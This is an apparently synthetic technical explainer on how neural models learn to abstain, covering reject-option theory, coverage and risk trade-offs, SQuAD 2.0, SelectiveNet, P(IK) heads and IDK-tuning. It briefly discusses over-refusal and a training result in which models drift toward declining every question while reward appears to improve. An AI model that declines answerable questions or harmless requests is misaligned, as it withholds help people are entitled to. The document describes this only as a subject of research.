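# How neural sequence models learn to abstain, refuse or stay silent

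## How a sequence model can decline to answer

A neural sequence model takes in a sequence, such as the words of a question or short slices of recorded speech, and produces another sequence piece by piece. Chatbots, translation systems and voice assistants run on such models. By default, the models produce an output for any input. A language model asked for the birthplace of an obscure painter will usually name a town, whether or not its training text contained the fact, because the text after such a question normally names one. Developers who want the model to decline have to give it a way to decline and then teach it when to do so.

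### Why the default is to answer

A language model writes text one token at a time. Each token is a word or part of a word from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each layer and position, the model represents its input as a vector of numbers called a hidden state. A final layer converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In an example that *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) takes from a standard textbook, the model is given "Thanks for all the" and computes a probability for "fish" and every other possible next word. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

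If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax exponentiates each token's score and divides by the total, so the probabilities are always positive and add up to 1 across the vocabulary. Giving every token a low score doesn't avoid this, because only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and scores of −98, −99 and −100 give the same result. A model with no basis for choosing can at best spread its probability over many tokens, and the program will still pick one. Such a spread doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks an answer, because a model that has the right answer may divide its probability among several ways of wording it.

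Most models have a vocabulary entry that marks the end of the text, so even a model that ends its reply at once does so by giving that entry a high probability. Declining therefore has to take the form of a token, a phrase made of tokens, or something outside the softmax.

### Abstention, refusal and silence

Models decline in three distinct ways. *Abstention* means declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or because nobody could answer the question as asked. For example, a model that has seen little text about the German director Christoph Schlingensief abstains if it replies "I don't know" when asked for his occupation. *Refusal* means declining a request that the model may be able to fulfill, because fulfilling it would break a rule or cause harm. An example is a user's request for help tracking down a former partner who has moved away to escape him. *Silence* means producing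 no visible output when output was possible, as when a voice assistant hears "Book a table for, um" and waits for the speaker to finish.

A model over-abstains when it declines a question it could have answered, and over-refuses when it declines a harmless request. Silence at the wrong moment may delay a reply or lose it entirely.

Published work often uses these terms more loosely. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including safety refusals. It also counts partial cases, such as a reply that disclaims knowledge and then offers a guess. It treats ignoring a question as a failure to follow instructions rather than as abstention, so its scheme does not include silence as defined here.

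### Grounds for declining

Wen and colleagues sort the reasons for declining into three groups. The first is problems with the query. "What causes the symptoms?" is incomplete, and no person or model could know the answer to "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" The second is gaps in the model's knowledge. The Schlingensief question has an answer, which a different model might be able to give. The third is human values, which covers threats to safety, privacy and fairness.

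The survey expresses this as a formula. Let $x$ be the query and $y$ a candidate response. A function $a(x)$ scores whether the query is answerable, $c(x, y)$ scores the model's confidence in the response, and $h$ scores how well the query, or the query and response together, fit human values. The system declines if any score falls below its own threshold. It can compute $a(x)$ before it generates anything, but $c(x, y)$ in this form requires a draft answer.

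None of the three scores can replace another. A model may be almost certain that its instructions for making a poison are correct, so a confidence check would not block them. The boundaries between the categories are less clear than the formula suggests, though. Wen and colleagues file "Can you promise to keep my secrets?" under human values because it treats the model as a person, but one could as easily call it a question with a false premise.

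Timing is a fourth reason to stay silent. The survey's framework leaves it out because it starts from an existing query, whereas a listening system must first decide whether there is a query yet. A correct, harmless and confident answer such as "It is raining" can still be the wrong output while the user is in the middle of a sentence, even if it would be right two seconds later.

### Where the decision can sit

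The easiest option to add or remove is a filter after generation. The model writes an answer, a confidence estimator scores how likely it is to be correct, and the system withholds the answer if the score falls below a threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, call this selective answering. Their estimators include the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the model's own judgment, when prompted separately, of whether the answer is true, and a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state at the end of the answer. The answering model does not change, and an operator can move the threshold at any time. However, the system still has to generate the answers it withholds.

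An output head can make the decision earlier. A head is a small layer that reads the hidden state and produces one kind of output. One head scores the vocabulary, and a developer can add a second that decides whether to answer. Because the second head has its own output, a decision not to answer does not have to outscore any tokens. Kadavath and colleagues trained such a head in 2022 to estimate the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, as Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. A head can work only if the hidden state contains the relevant information. This is one reason researchers look for directions (vectors) in the space of hidden states along which a property such as readiness to refuse varies.

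A third option is to keep the softmax and add a special token to the vocabulary, one that stands for an action instead of a piece of text. *I Don't Know* (2024) adds a token that represents lack of knowledge, gives it a random starting vector, and trains the model to shift probability onto it when the model is uncertain. If the model was about to wrongly complete a sentence with "Germany", it can put that probability on the new token instead. The probabilities still add up to 1, but one of the possible outputs now means "no answer".

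Finally, a model can decline in ordinary words, such as "I don't know" or "I can't help with that". It generates these replies from the same vocabulary and by the same procedure as any other sentence, so the developer doesn't need to add any components. But the replies can be hard to recognise, because a sentence that begins with "I'm not certain" may go on to give an answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring one exact string, "IDK", but chat systems in general use need keyword rules or a second model to sort replies into answers and non-answers.

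### When declining pays

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score of answering is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-L) = p(1+L) - L$$

Answering beats declining when this is greater than 0, that is, when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The threshold $t$ depends only on the penalty. The table lists $t$ for four penalties and shows the expected score for a question that the model has an 80% chance of getting right.

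| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score of answering at p = 0.8 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | answer |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 | decline |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero. Any guess with some chance of success then beats declining, so tests that count only correct answers reward guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A penalty of 100 puts the threshold at about 99%.

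One can also start from the threshold and solve for the penalty, which gives $L = t/(1-t)$. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the user states the threshold in the prompt and this formula sets the penalty. Other works write the same rule with different numbers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a correct answer scores $1-t$, an error scores $-t$ and declining scores 0, so at a threshold of 0.85 a correct answer scores 0.15 and an error scores $-0.85$. Moon tests models on a scale that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for declining and 0 for an error. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every score, changes the totals but not the best decision on any question.

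The idea predates language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived an optimal rejection rule for pattern recognition systems, which sort inputs into classes. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) describe the rule in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*. An error incurs a loss of 1, rejecting the input incurs a loss of $\varepsilon$, and the best classifier rejects whenever its expected loss from answering exceeds $\varepsilon$. That expected loss is $1-p$, so the classifier should answer when $p > 1 - \varepsilon$. A rejection loss of 0.25 therefore corresponds to $L = 3$. Statisticians call this the reject option. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) describe it as a third decision that expresses doubt, added to the two classes of a yes-or-no classifier, and give diagnosing tumours as a case where it is needed.

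The rule determines what to do once $p$ is known, but it does not supply $p$, so a model that poorly estimates its chances of being correct can apply the rule correctly and still lose points. A model that is told the rule may also fail to apply it. Moon gave open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters both the threshold and the probability that a candidate answer was correct, and their decisions barely changed with the threshold.

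### Coverage and risk

Two numbers describe the result of any policy for declining to answer. *Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the model answers nothing, coverage is zero and risk is undefined.

In this example, a model drafts answers to ten questions, with confidence scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.20. The drafts at 0.80, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.20 are wrong, and the other six are right. The next table applies the four thresholds above and scores each policy with its matching penalty.

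| Threshold (penalty) | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Total score | Score if all ten are answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (L = 0) | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 (L = 1) | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 0.75 (L = 3) | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 1 | −6 |
| 0.9 (L = 9) | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 3 | −30 |

Raising the threshold lowers the risk here, but it also withholds some correct drafts. At 0.75 the system withholds five drafts, two of which (scored 0.70 and 0.60) were right. Those two are over-abstentions in hindsight, although declining was the right decision given their scores. The system also released a wrong draft scored 0.80, which was a reasonable decision given that score.

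Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, mean little separately. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to just under 5%, against 72%. To tell which is better at choosing what to decline, one has to compare their risk at the same coverage, since the second might also reach 99% if it kept only its most confident answers.

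An operator may prefer to cap the risk or set a minimum coverage instead of naming a penalty. Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of policy, which ranks inputs by expected loss, accepts those below a cut-off, rejects those above it, and if necessary decides at random for inputs exactly on it. So if someone can tune the cut-off on questions with known answers, a confidence estimator only has to put the questions in the right order. A model that must obey an instruction such as "answer only if you are at least 75% sure" also needs accurate confidence values.

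### How training teaches a model to decline

*Supervised fine-tuning*, one of two training methods that recur throughout this subject, is further training of an existing model on example inputs paired with the outputs that the developer wants. At each position in the target output, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability the model gives to the correct next token. To teach abstention, a developer can pair some questions with "I don't know" and others with their answers. Choosing which questions get which target is hard because a question that one model cannot answer may be easy for another. The developer therefore commonly has to test the model first, and the resulting labels fit only the version tested.

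In *reinforcement learning* the developer provides a way of scoring outputs instead of the outputs themselves. The model produces its own attempts, and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. A common variant samples several attempts at the same question and compares each with their average. Suppose two of five attempts are right, two are wrong and one is "I don't know". With $L = 0$ the average score is 0.4. The abstention and the wrong answers are all 0.4 below it, so training discourages them equally. With $L = 3$ the average is −0.8. The abstention is now 0.8 above average and the wrong answers are 2.2 below, so training makes the abstention more likely. The method can only strengthen what the model produces, so Mohamadi and colleagues add to every training problem an instruction that permits the model to abstain.

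Training may not reach the threshold rule even when that rule is the best policy under the reward. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that under certain conditions a model trained on rewards of 1, 0 and $-L$ drifts towards declining every question. As it does so, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress on a chart of the training run.

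## A separate output for "no answer"

Much of the early work on a dedicated output for declining involved systems that read passages or sorted images rather than chatbots. Such an output gives the operator a score for each question and a threshold to adjust. The hard part is teaching the model what score to give, which usually requires labels showing when it should decline. The systems differ mainly in where those labels come from.

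### Questions that the passage does not answer

SQuAD is a reading test from Stanford in which a system receives a Wikipedia passage and a question, and marks the words in the passage that answer it. Every question in the first version had an answer, so a system could score well by picking the most closely related words without checking that they answered the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the passages do not answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to fit the topic and made sure each passage contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one passage mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, which the passage doesn't give, but the name of the 1940 law could be mistaken for it.

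The best system Rajpurkar and colleagues tested in 2018 scored 66.3 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. Humans scored 89.5. A system that declined every question would have scored 48.9, because almost half the test questions had no answer. When systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half the time they gave exactly the plausible answer that the worker who wrote the question had in mind.

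Later that year *BERT* (2018) reached 83.1 with a simple scoring rule. BERT is a language model that reads a whole text at once instead of generating one, and it represents each passage token $i$ by a hidden state $T_i$. Fine-tuning adds a vector $S$ for the start of an answer and a vector $E$ for its end. A span from token $i$ to token $j$ scores $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$. Every input also opens with a marker token, whose hidden state is $C$. Training treats an unanswerable question as if its answer started and ended at this marker, so the score for "no answer" is

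$$s_{\text{null}} = S \cdot C + E \cdot C$$

The system answers with the best span only if that span scores higher than $s_{\text{null}} + \tau$. Developers choose the margin $\tau$ by trying values on a development set, questions with known answers that are kept out of training.

The next table shows how this works for five questions about the conservation passage, using invented scores. For example, on the question about the treaty's name, the span "Bald Eagle Protection Act" has a start score of 3.1 and an end score of 2.9, while the marker has scores of 2.4 and 2.8. In these examples, the highest-scoring span is the right answer whenever the passage contains one.

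| Question | Answer in passage? | Best span | No answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the 1937 treaty prohibit? | yes | 9.1 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| What year is the Bald Eagle Protection Act from? | yes | 7.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Which law dates from 1929? | yes | 5.9 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| What was the name of the 1937 treaty? | no | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Which laws faced significant opposition? | no | 3.6 | 5.1 | −1.5 |

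With $\tau = 0$ the system answers the first four questions and gets the treaty wrong. With $\tau = 2$ it avoids that error but withholds the correct answer about the 1929 law. With $\tau = 1$ it handles all five correctly, so the developer would choose a value near 1.

That choice suits the test's scoring, which penalizes a wrong answer and an unnecessary "no answer" equally. The best margin can also depend on the share of questions that are unanswerable. In SQuAD 2.0, that share is a third in the training set and about half in the test set. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest this is one reason a tuned threshold did slightly better than taking the most probable option.

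The labels in SQuAD 2.0 hold for every system, because a passage either contains the answer or doesn't. When a model answers from memory or recognises images, whether it should answer depends on the model. The SQuAD 2.0 labels are also fairly accurate. The researchers manually checked 100 questions labelled unanswerable, and 93 of them were.

### A selection head trained with the predictor

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, did without labels for declining. Their network learned what to reject from its own errors, given only the usual correct answers and a target coverage. The network has a shared body and a prediction head that classifies the input. A selection head outputs a number $g$ between 0 and 1, and the network answers if $g$ is above 0.5. Both heads learn together. If $\ell_i$ is the prediction error on training example $i$, $\bar g$ the average of $g$ and $c$ the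 target coverage, training minimises

$$\frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, g_i}{\sum_i g_i} + \lambda \max(0,\; c - \bar g)^2$$

The fraction is the average error on accepted examples, and the other term penalises the network for accepting too few. Suppose three images have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0 (invented numbers), the target is to accept 70% of images, and $\lambda$ is 32, the value used in the experiments. Accepting all three gives a total of 1.1. Rejecting the worst image lowers the total to about 0.19, but also rejecting the 0.2 image raises it to 4.4, almost entirely because of the penalty. Training therefore lowers $g$ for the worst image and keeps it high for the others.

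With this rule alone, the network could settle on a set of easy images before learning useful features. To prevent that, a third head classifies every training image regardless of $g$. The finished system does not use this head.

Geifman and El-Yaniv compared training for a fixed coverage to an exam with ten topics in which students answer only five questions. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics should do better than one who has to study all ten. Training for a fixed coverage did reduce errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. At 75% coverage, SelectiveNet misclassified 0.48% of the images it accepted, while an ordinary network that rejected images with a low top softmax probability misclassified 0.63%. At 95% coverage the figures were 4.16% and 4.55%. A network trained for 75% coverage accepted 80% of the test images, but resetting the selection head's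 threshold on a separate batch of images, which needed no labels, corrected this. The experiments covered images and one table of data on the strength of concrete, but no text.

The selection head itself may not explain SelectiveNet's gains. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) cites earlier work in which SelectiveNet did better when it rejected inputs based on its top softmax probability instead of the selection head's output. If that holds generally, much of the benefit comes from training the predictor on a chosen share of the data.

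### An extra class for abstaining

A classifier can also have "no prediction" as an extra class in its softmax. *Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trains this class with a loss taken from betting theory. The network splits its probability between the ordinary classes and "no prediction" as a gambler splits a stake between bets on horses and money held back. A bet on the winning horse returns $o$ times its amount, money held back keeps its value, and bets on the other horses are lost.

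Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, used this loss to train models that infer types in JavaScript and TypeScript programs, such as whether a variable holds a number or a string. If label $i$ is correct, the loss is

$$-\log(o\,p_i + p_{\text{abstain}})$$

A network that puts all its probability on "abstain" has a loss of $-\log 1 = 0$, whatever the correct label is. Now let it move a small amount $\varepsilon$ to a label that has probability $q$ of being correct. If the label is correct, the sum inside the logarithm becomes $1 + (o-1)\varepsilon$ and the loss falls by about $(o-1)\varepsilon$. Otherwise the sum becomes $1 - \varepsilon$ and the loss rises by about $\varepsilon$. The average change is

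$$-q(o-1)\varepsilon + (1-q)\varepsilon = (1 - qo)\,\varepsilon$$

This is negative only if $q > 1/o$. With $o = 2$, the network gains by putting probability on a label only if the label is more likely right than wrong. Otherwise it does best to put all the probability on "abstain". The payoff $o$ has the same effect as the penalty $L$ for wrong answers, with $L = 1/(o-1)$.

Above that point the probability shifts gradually from "abstain" to the label. At $o = 2$, if a label has a 60% chance of being correct, the network does best to put 0.2 on the label and 0.8 on "abstain". At 90%, it should put 0.8 on the label and 0.2 on "abstain". Developers can therefore set a threshold on the abstain probability after training. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a rule for when to answer, which is to do so if $o$ times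 the top label's probability exceeds the abstain probability. For an ideally trained network with $o = 2$, that means answering when the top label has more than a two-thirds chance of being correct.

Liu and colleagues proved that the payoff has to lie between 1 and the number of classes. Above that range the best strategy is always to bet everything, and below it the best strategy is to bet nothing. Bielik and Vechev started at the top of the range, with a payoff of nine for nine type labels, and gradually lowered it towards 1, so that the network learned to predict types before it learned to decline. Their final series of seven networks was right on 99.9% of its predictions, but it made predictions for only about 30% of the cases. A single network covered 17 to 20%. The few remaining errors involved code structures missing from the training data. The loss can't prevent such errors, because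 it makes the network decline only where the network's own estimate of $q$ is low.

The payoff controls how often a network abstains only indirectly. Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, let the user set the rate. Their loss for correct label $j$ is

$$-\log(p_j + p_{\text{abstain}}) - \alpha \log(1 - p_{\text{abstain}})$$

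With the first term alone, the network would learn to abstain on everything, so the second term penalizes abstaining. During training, a controller adjusts $\alpha$ to keep the share of abstentions near the chosen rate. On synthetic climate maps, some with deliberately wrong labels, this method beat ordinary networks at the same coverage by up to 4.5 percentage points.

### Predicting whether a language model knows the answer

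In a language model, an abstain class becomes an extra token in the vocabulary. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) instead added a separate head that takes the hidden state at the last token of the question and outputs P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that the model knows the answer. Speech models can use a similar head to time short listener responses such as "mm-hm".

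To create the labels, the researchers sampled 30 of the model's answers to each question and checked them. If 20 were right, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", which taught the head to output about two-thirds. This measures how often the model is right, which does not always reflect what it knows. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time if it picked numbers at random.

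Kadavath and colleagues trained the head and the 52-billion-parameter model under it on trivia questions, then tested them on other tasks. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher score than one it usually can't. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
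| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-trained head's ranking carried over very well to arithmetic but only weakly to story completion. Its score values carried over less well than the ranking. On story completion it gave low scores to nearly everything, so a threshold chosen on trivia would have made the model decline far too often. Broader training fixed this, but it made the head overconfident on the word problems, where the trivia-trained head had been underconfident. Neither version had trained on word problems.

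The head responded to information in the prompt, although it was trained on questions without source articles. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model had a P(IK) of 18%. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%.

A head like this might learn only which questions are hard for everyone. To test that, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right. Model A averaged 0.463 on its own questions and 0.408 on B's, while model B averaged 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on A's. The score therefore depends partly on the particular model, but the gap is only about six points, and general difficulty probably accounts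 for most of the score.

### Withholding answers in a retrieval system

Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, put a head of this general kind into commercial use at the bank Capital One. When a customer support agent there asks a question, a system retrieves internal documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Unlike P(IK), the classifier filters answers after they are drafted. It runs the question, documents and draft through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and collects the hidden states for the draft's tokens. A small recurrent network processes these states in order and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. Only the small network needs training. Specialists provided the labels by judging a sample of answers that agents had marked as useful or not.

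The classifier's AUROC was 0.772, compared with 0.663 for a score based on token probabilities and 0.590 for a commercial checker from the company Vectara. Its effect depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Drafts withheld | Shown answers that are correct | Correct drafts that users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 14.4% | 94% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 29.9% | 95% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 52.0% | 97% | 52% |

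The threshold of 0.5 that Huang and colleagues highlight seems to withhold too many correct drafts. Of 1,000 drafts, about 900 are correct and 100 wrong. At 0.5 the system withholds 299 drafts, roughly 240 of them correct, and still shows about 40 wrong ones. At 0.1 it withholds 144, roughly 100 of them correct, and removes about half of the wrong ones. The higher threshold makes sense only if a wrong answer does far more harm than a missing one, as Huang and colleagues assume for a bank.

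The classifier worked at least as well on hidden states from layer 16, halfway through the model, as on those from the last layer, layer 32. At 73% recall, the level given by the 0.5 threshold, the share of shown answers that were correct rose to 97%. The average check time fell from 221 to 139 milliseconds. The check still requires a second pass through the language model and access to its hidden states. If the bank switches to another model, it may have to retrain the classifier.

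## An "I don't know" token in the vocabulary

The classifier at Capital One needs labels from specialists and a second pass through a language model. An "I don't know" token avoids the second pass because the softmax gives it a probability with every prediction. Ordinary text can also supply the labels, since each prediction can be checked against the next word in the document.

### Moving part of the target

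*I Don't Know* uses this signal in a method called IDK-tuning. The researchers took existing models, added an IDK token, and continued training on general text. Normally the training target at each position puts a probability of 1 on the correct next token. In IDK-tuning, when the model's most probable token is wrong, a share $\lambda$ of the target moves to the IDK token and the correct token keeps $1-\lambda$. The researchers call $\lambda$ the uncertainty factor:

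$$\lambda = \Pi \left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{top}}}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{top}}$ is the highest probability the model gives to any token, and $\Pi$ is a cap, which the researchers set at 0.5. If the model's top token is correct, $\lambda$ is zero.

Suppose a sentence about a painter continues with "Lyon", but the model gives "Lyon" 0.2 and "Paris" 0.5 (invented numbers). Then $\lambda = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.2/0.5) = 0.3$. With $\lambda$ held fixed, a training step pushes each token's score in proportion to the target minus the current probability:

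| Token | Probability now | Ordinary target | Ordinary push | IDK-tuning target | IDK-tuning push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.20 | 1 | +0.80 | 0.7 | +0.50 |
| Paris | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| IDK | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.3 | +0.29 |
| All others | 0.29 | 0 | −0.29 | 0 | −0.29 |

The model still learns that the answer was Lyon, but less strongly, and it also learns that IDK would have been a reasonable output.

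Because of the cap, IDK never gets a larger target than the correct token in any single example, but it can still become the model's top prediction. Suppose the model trains on many sentences about obscure painters and can't match the painters to their towns. The correct town varies from sentence to sentence, while IDK gets a share of the target in nearly all of them.

Despite its name, the uncertainty factor $\lambda$ is largest for confident mistakes, which a confidence threshold would miss. A model that gives 0.95 to a wrong token and 0.01 to the correct one gets a $\lambda$ of 0.49. A model that spreads its probability thinly, with 0.05 on a wrong token and 0.04 on the correct one, gets only 0.1, so $\lambda$ doesn't measure how widely the probability is spread.

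When the model's top token is correct, training adds a penalty of $-\log(1 - p_{\text{IDK}})$, which is about 0.01 if IDK's probability is 1% and 0.69 if it is 50%. Without the cap and this penalty, the model learned to put most of its probability on IDK everywhere.

### What IDK-tuning gains and loses

The largest model in the experiments was Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The researchers trained it on about a billion tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text, and then had it complete factual sentences from five benchmarks. *Precision* is the share of attempted answers that are right, or one minus the risk. *Recall* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Dividing recall by precision gives the coverage in the last column.

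| Benchmark | Precision and recall before | Precision after | Recall after | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1% | 71.1% | 40.6% | 57% |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2% | 88.5% | 65.5% | 74% |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8% | 72.0% | 44.3% | 62% |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 72.5% | 52.0% | 72% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 78.1% | 20.5% | 26% |

On average, precision rose by 26 percentage points and recall fell by 6. *I Don't Know* describes the loss of recall as small, which is fair for TriviaQA but not for PopQA, where the model gave over 40% fewer correct answers. But its wrong answers on PopQA also fell, from 64.5% of all questions to about 6%. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining, the tuned model scores higher on PopQA if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of a point.

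When the researchers trained Mistral 7B on the same sample with the ordinary target, it scored about the same as before, so the extra text does not explain the gains. IDK-tuning's advantage over other ways of declining was smaller. One rival method samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and declines if no group holds a majority. Its precision was within about 4 points of IDK-tuning's on four of the benchmarks and 9 points lower on PopQA, with similar recall. But it has to generate several answers per question, whereas IDK-tuning needs only one.

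The method failed on the smallest models, the Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters. They initially gave IDK a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous. At the worst point, the 160-million-parameter model predicted no tokens correctly. Pythia models with 410 million parameters or more trained without this problem.

Longer texts are also difficult, since a model may mispredict the next word simply because the same idea can be worded in different ways. When the researchers tested summarisation, they ignored the IDK token because it was likely to appear somewhere in a long output. With the token ignored, the summaries were nearly as good as the original model's. The researchers suggest restricting the training to names and other factual words.

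### Using the token to choose between answers

*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same shift during supervised fine-tuning. Its method, Seal, adds a token called REJ, for "reject". Fine-tuning data often contains facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Training the model to state the occupation of a Peruvian politician it has barely read about may teach it to state occupations for other people it knows nothing about. On tokens that express such unlearned facts, Seal can move up to half of the target probability to REJ.

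In its main use, Seal doesn't decline at all. It uses beam search, which builds several candidate answers in parallel and keeps the highest-scoring ones, and it lowers the score of candidates during which REJ was probable. For a candidate $y$ with $n$ tokens, the score is

$$\log p(y) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{1 - p_{\text{REJ},t}}$$

Suppose one candidate has a log-probability of −2.0 and REJ has a probability of 0.5 at each of the candidate's tokens. The penalty is 0.69, so the score is −2.69. Another candidate has a log-probability of −2.3, but REJ has a probability of only 0.05 at each token, so its score is −2.35. The system, which never outputs REJ itself, picks the second candidate.

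On PopQA, Llama 3 8B got 32.3% of questions right after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.0% with Seal. On TriviaQA the figures were 64.1% and 66.5%. When the model wrote biographies, Seal raised the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported from 25.0% to 29.8%, still below the 33.1% measured before any fine-tuning. Without the special decoding, the Seal-trained model scored 36.3% on PopQA, so training accounted for more than half of the PopQA gain. The rest may come partly from beam search, since the comparison models picked one token at a time.

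An outside test that left out beam search was less favourable to Seal. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) compared Seal with ordinary fine-tuning and the paper's own method on three newer models, keeping the REJ penalty but training on general chat data. Averaged over three factual tests, Seal beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.1 points on Qwen3 8B, tied with it on Llama 3.1 8B and trailed it by 1.0 point on Qwen3 4B.

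One version of Seal can also abstain. If the model outputs REJ, the system discards the draft and has the model write "I am not sure" instead. When Huang and colleagues tested 500 PopQA questions, REJ's probability tended to be higher when the model could not answer. It was below 0.1 for about three-quarters of the questions the model could answer, while REJ was among the three most probable tokens for 78% of those it could not. This version also outperformed R-Tuning, which teaches models to express uncertainty in ordinary words.

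### Asking for more computation

In *Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a model can output "don't know" to postpone predicting the next word. It can do this after reading any token, and then receives a content-free pause token that gives it another step of computation. It can repeat this several times, but must choose a word at the last permitted step.

Suppose the model may pause once. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the probabilities it gives to the correct word before and after the pause, and $d$ the probability of "don't know" at the first step. The loss is

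$$-\log\big[(1-d)\,t_1 + d\,t_2\big]$$

If the pause would raise the probability of the correct word from 0.3 to 0.6, a $d$ of 0.8 gives an expected accuracy of $0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, and a higher $d$ would improve it further. If the pause wouldn't help, "don't know" has no benefit. Galashov and colleagues criticise IDK-tuning for needing several hand-made rules to stop the model from always choosing IDK. Their loss doesn't need such rules because "don't know" never replaces an answer.

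They compared this with an earlier method in which the model always waits for the last pause. With three pauses per token, Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 10.13, against 10.36 for the earlier method and 10.67 with no pauses. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the three versions scored 54.0%, 52.7% and 49.2%. A smaller Gemma model rarely paused after fragments such as "didn" and "according", where the next token is easy to predict, and usually paused longer after plural nouns such as "patients" and "games".

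These gains are in prediction, and the experiments do not show whether the model can recognise a question it can never answer. More computation can help the model use what it has read, but it can't supply a missing fact. The "don't know" output is closer to the silence tokens that some speech models output until they start speaking.

### Abstaining on nonsense

In *All We Also Need Is ABSTAIN*, Kanber (2025) shuffled the inputs of some training examples or replaced parts of them at random, and made a new ABSTAIN token the correct output for those examples. Creating labels this way doesn't require anyone to write unanswerable questions or test what the model knows.

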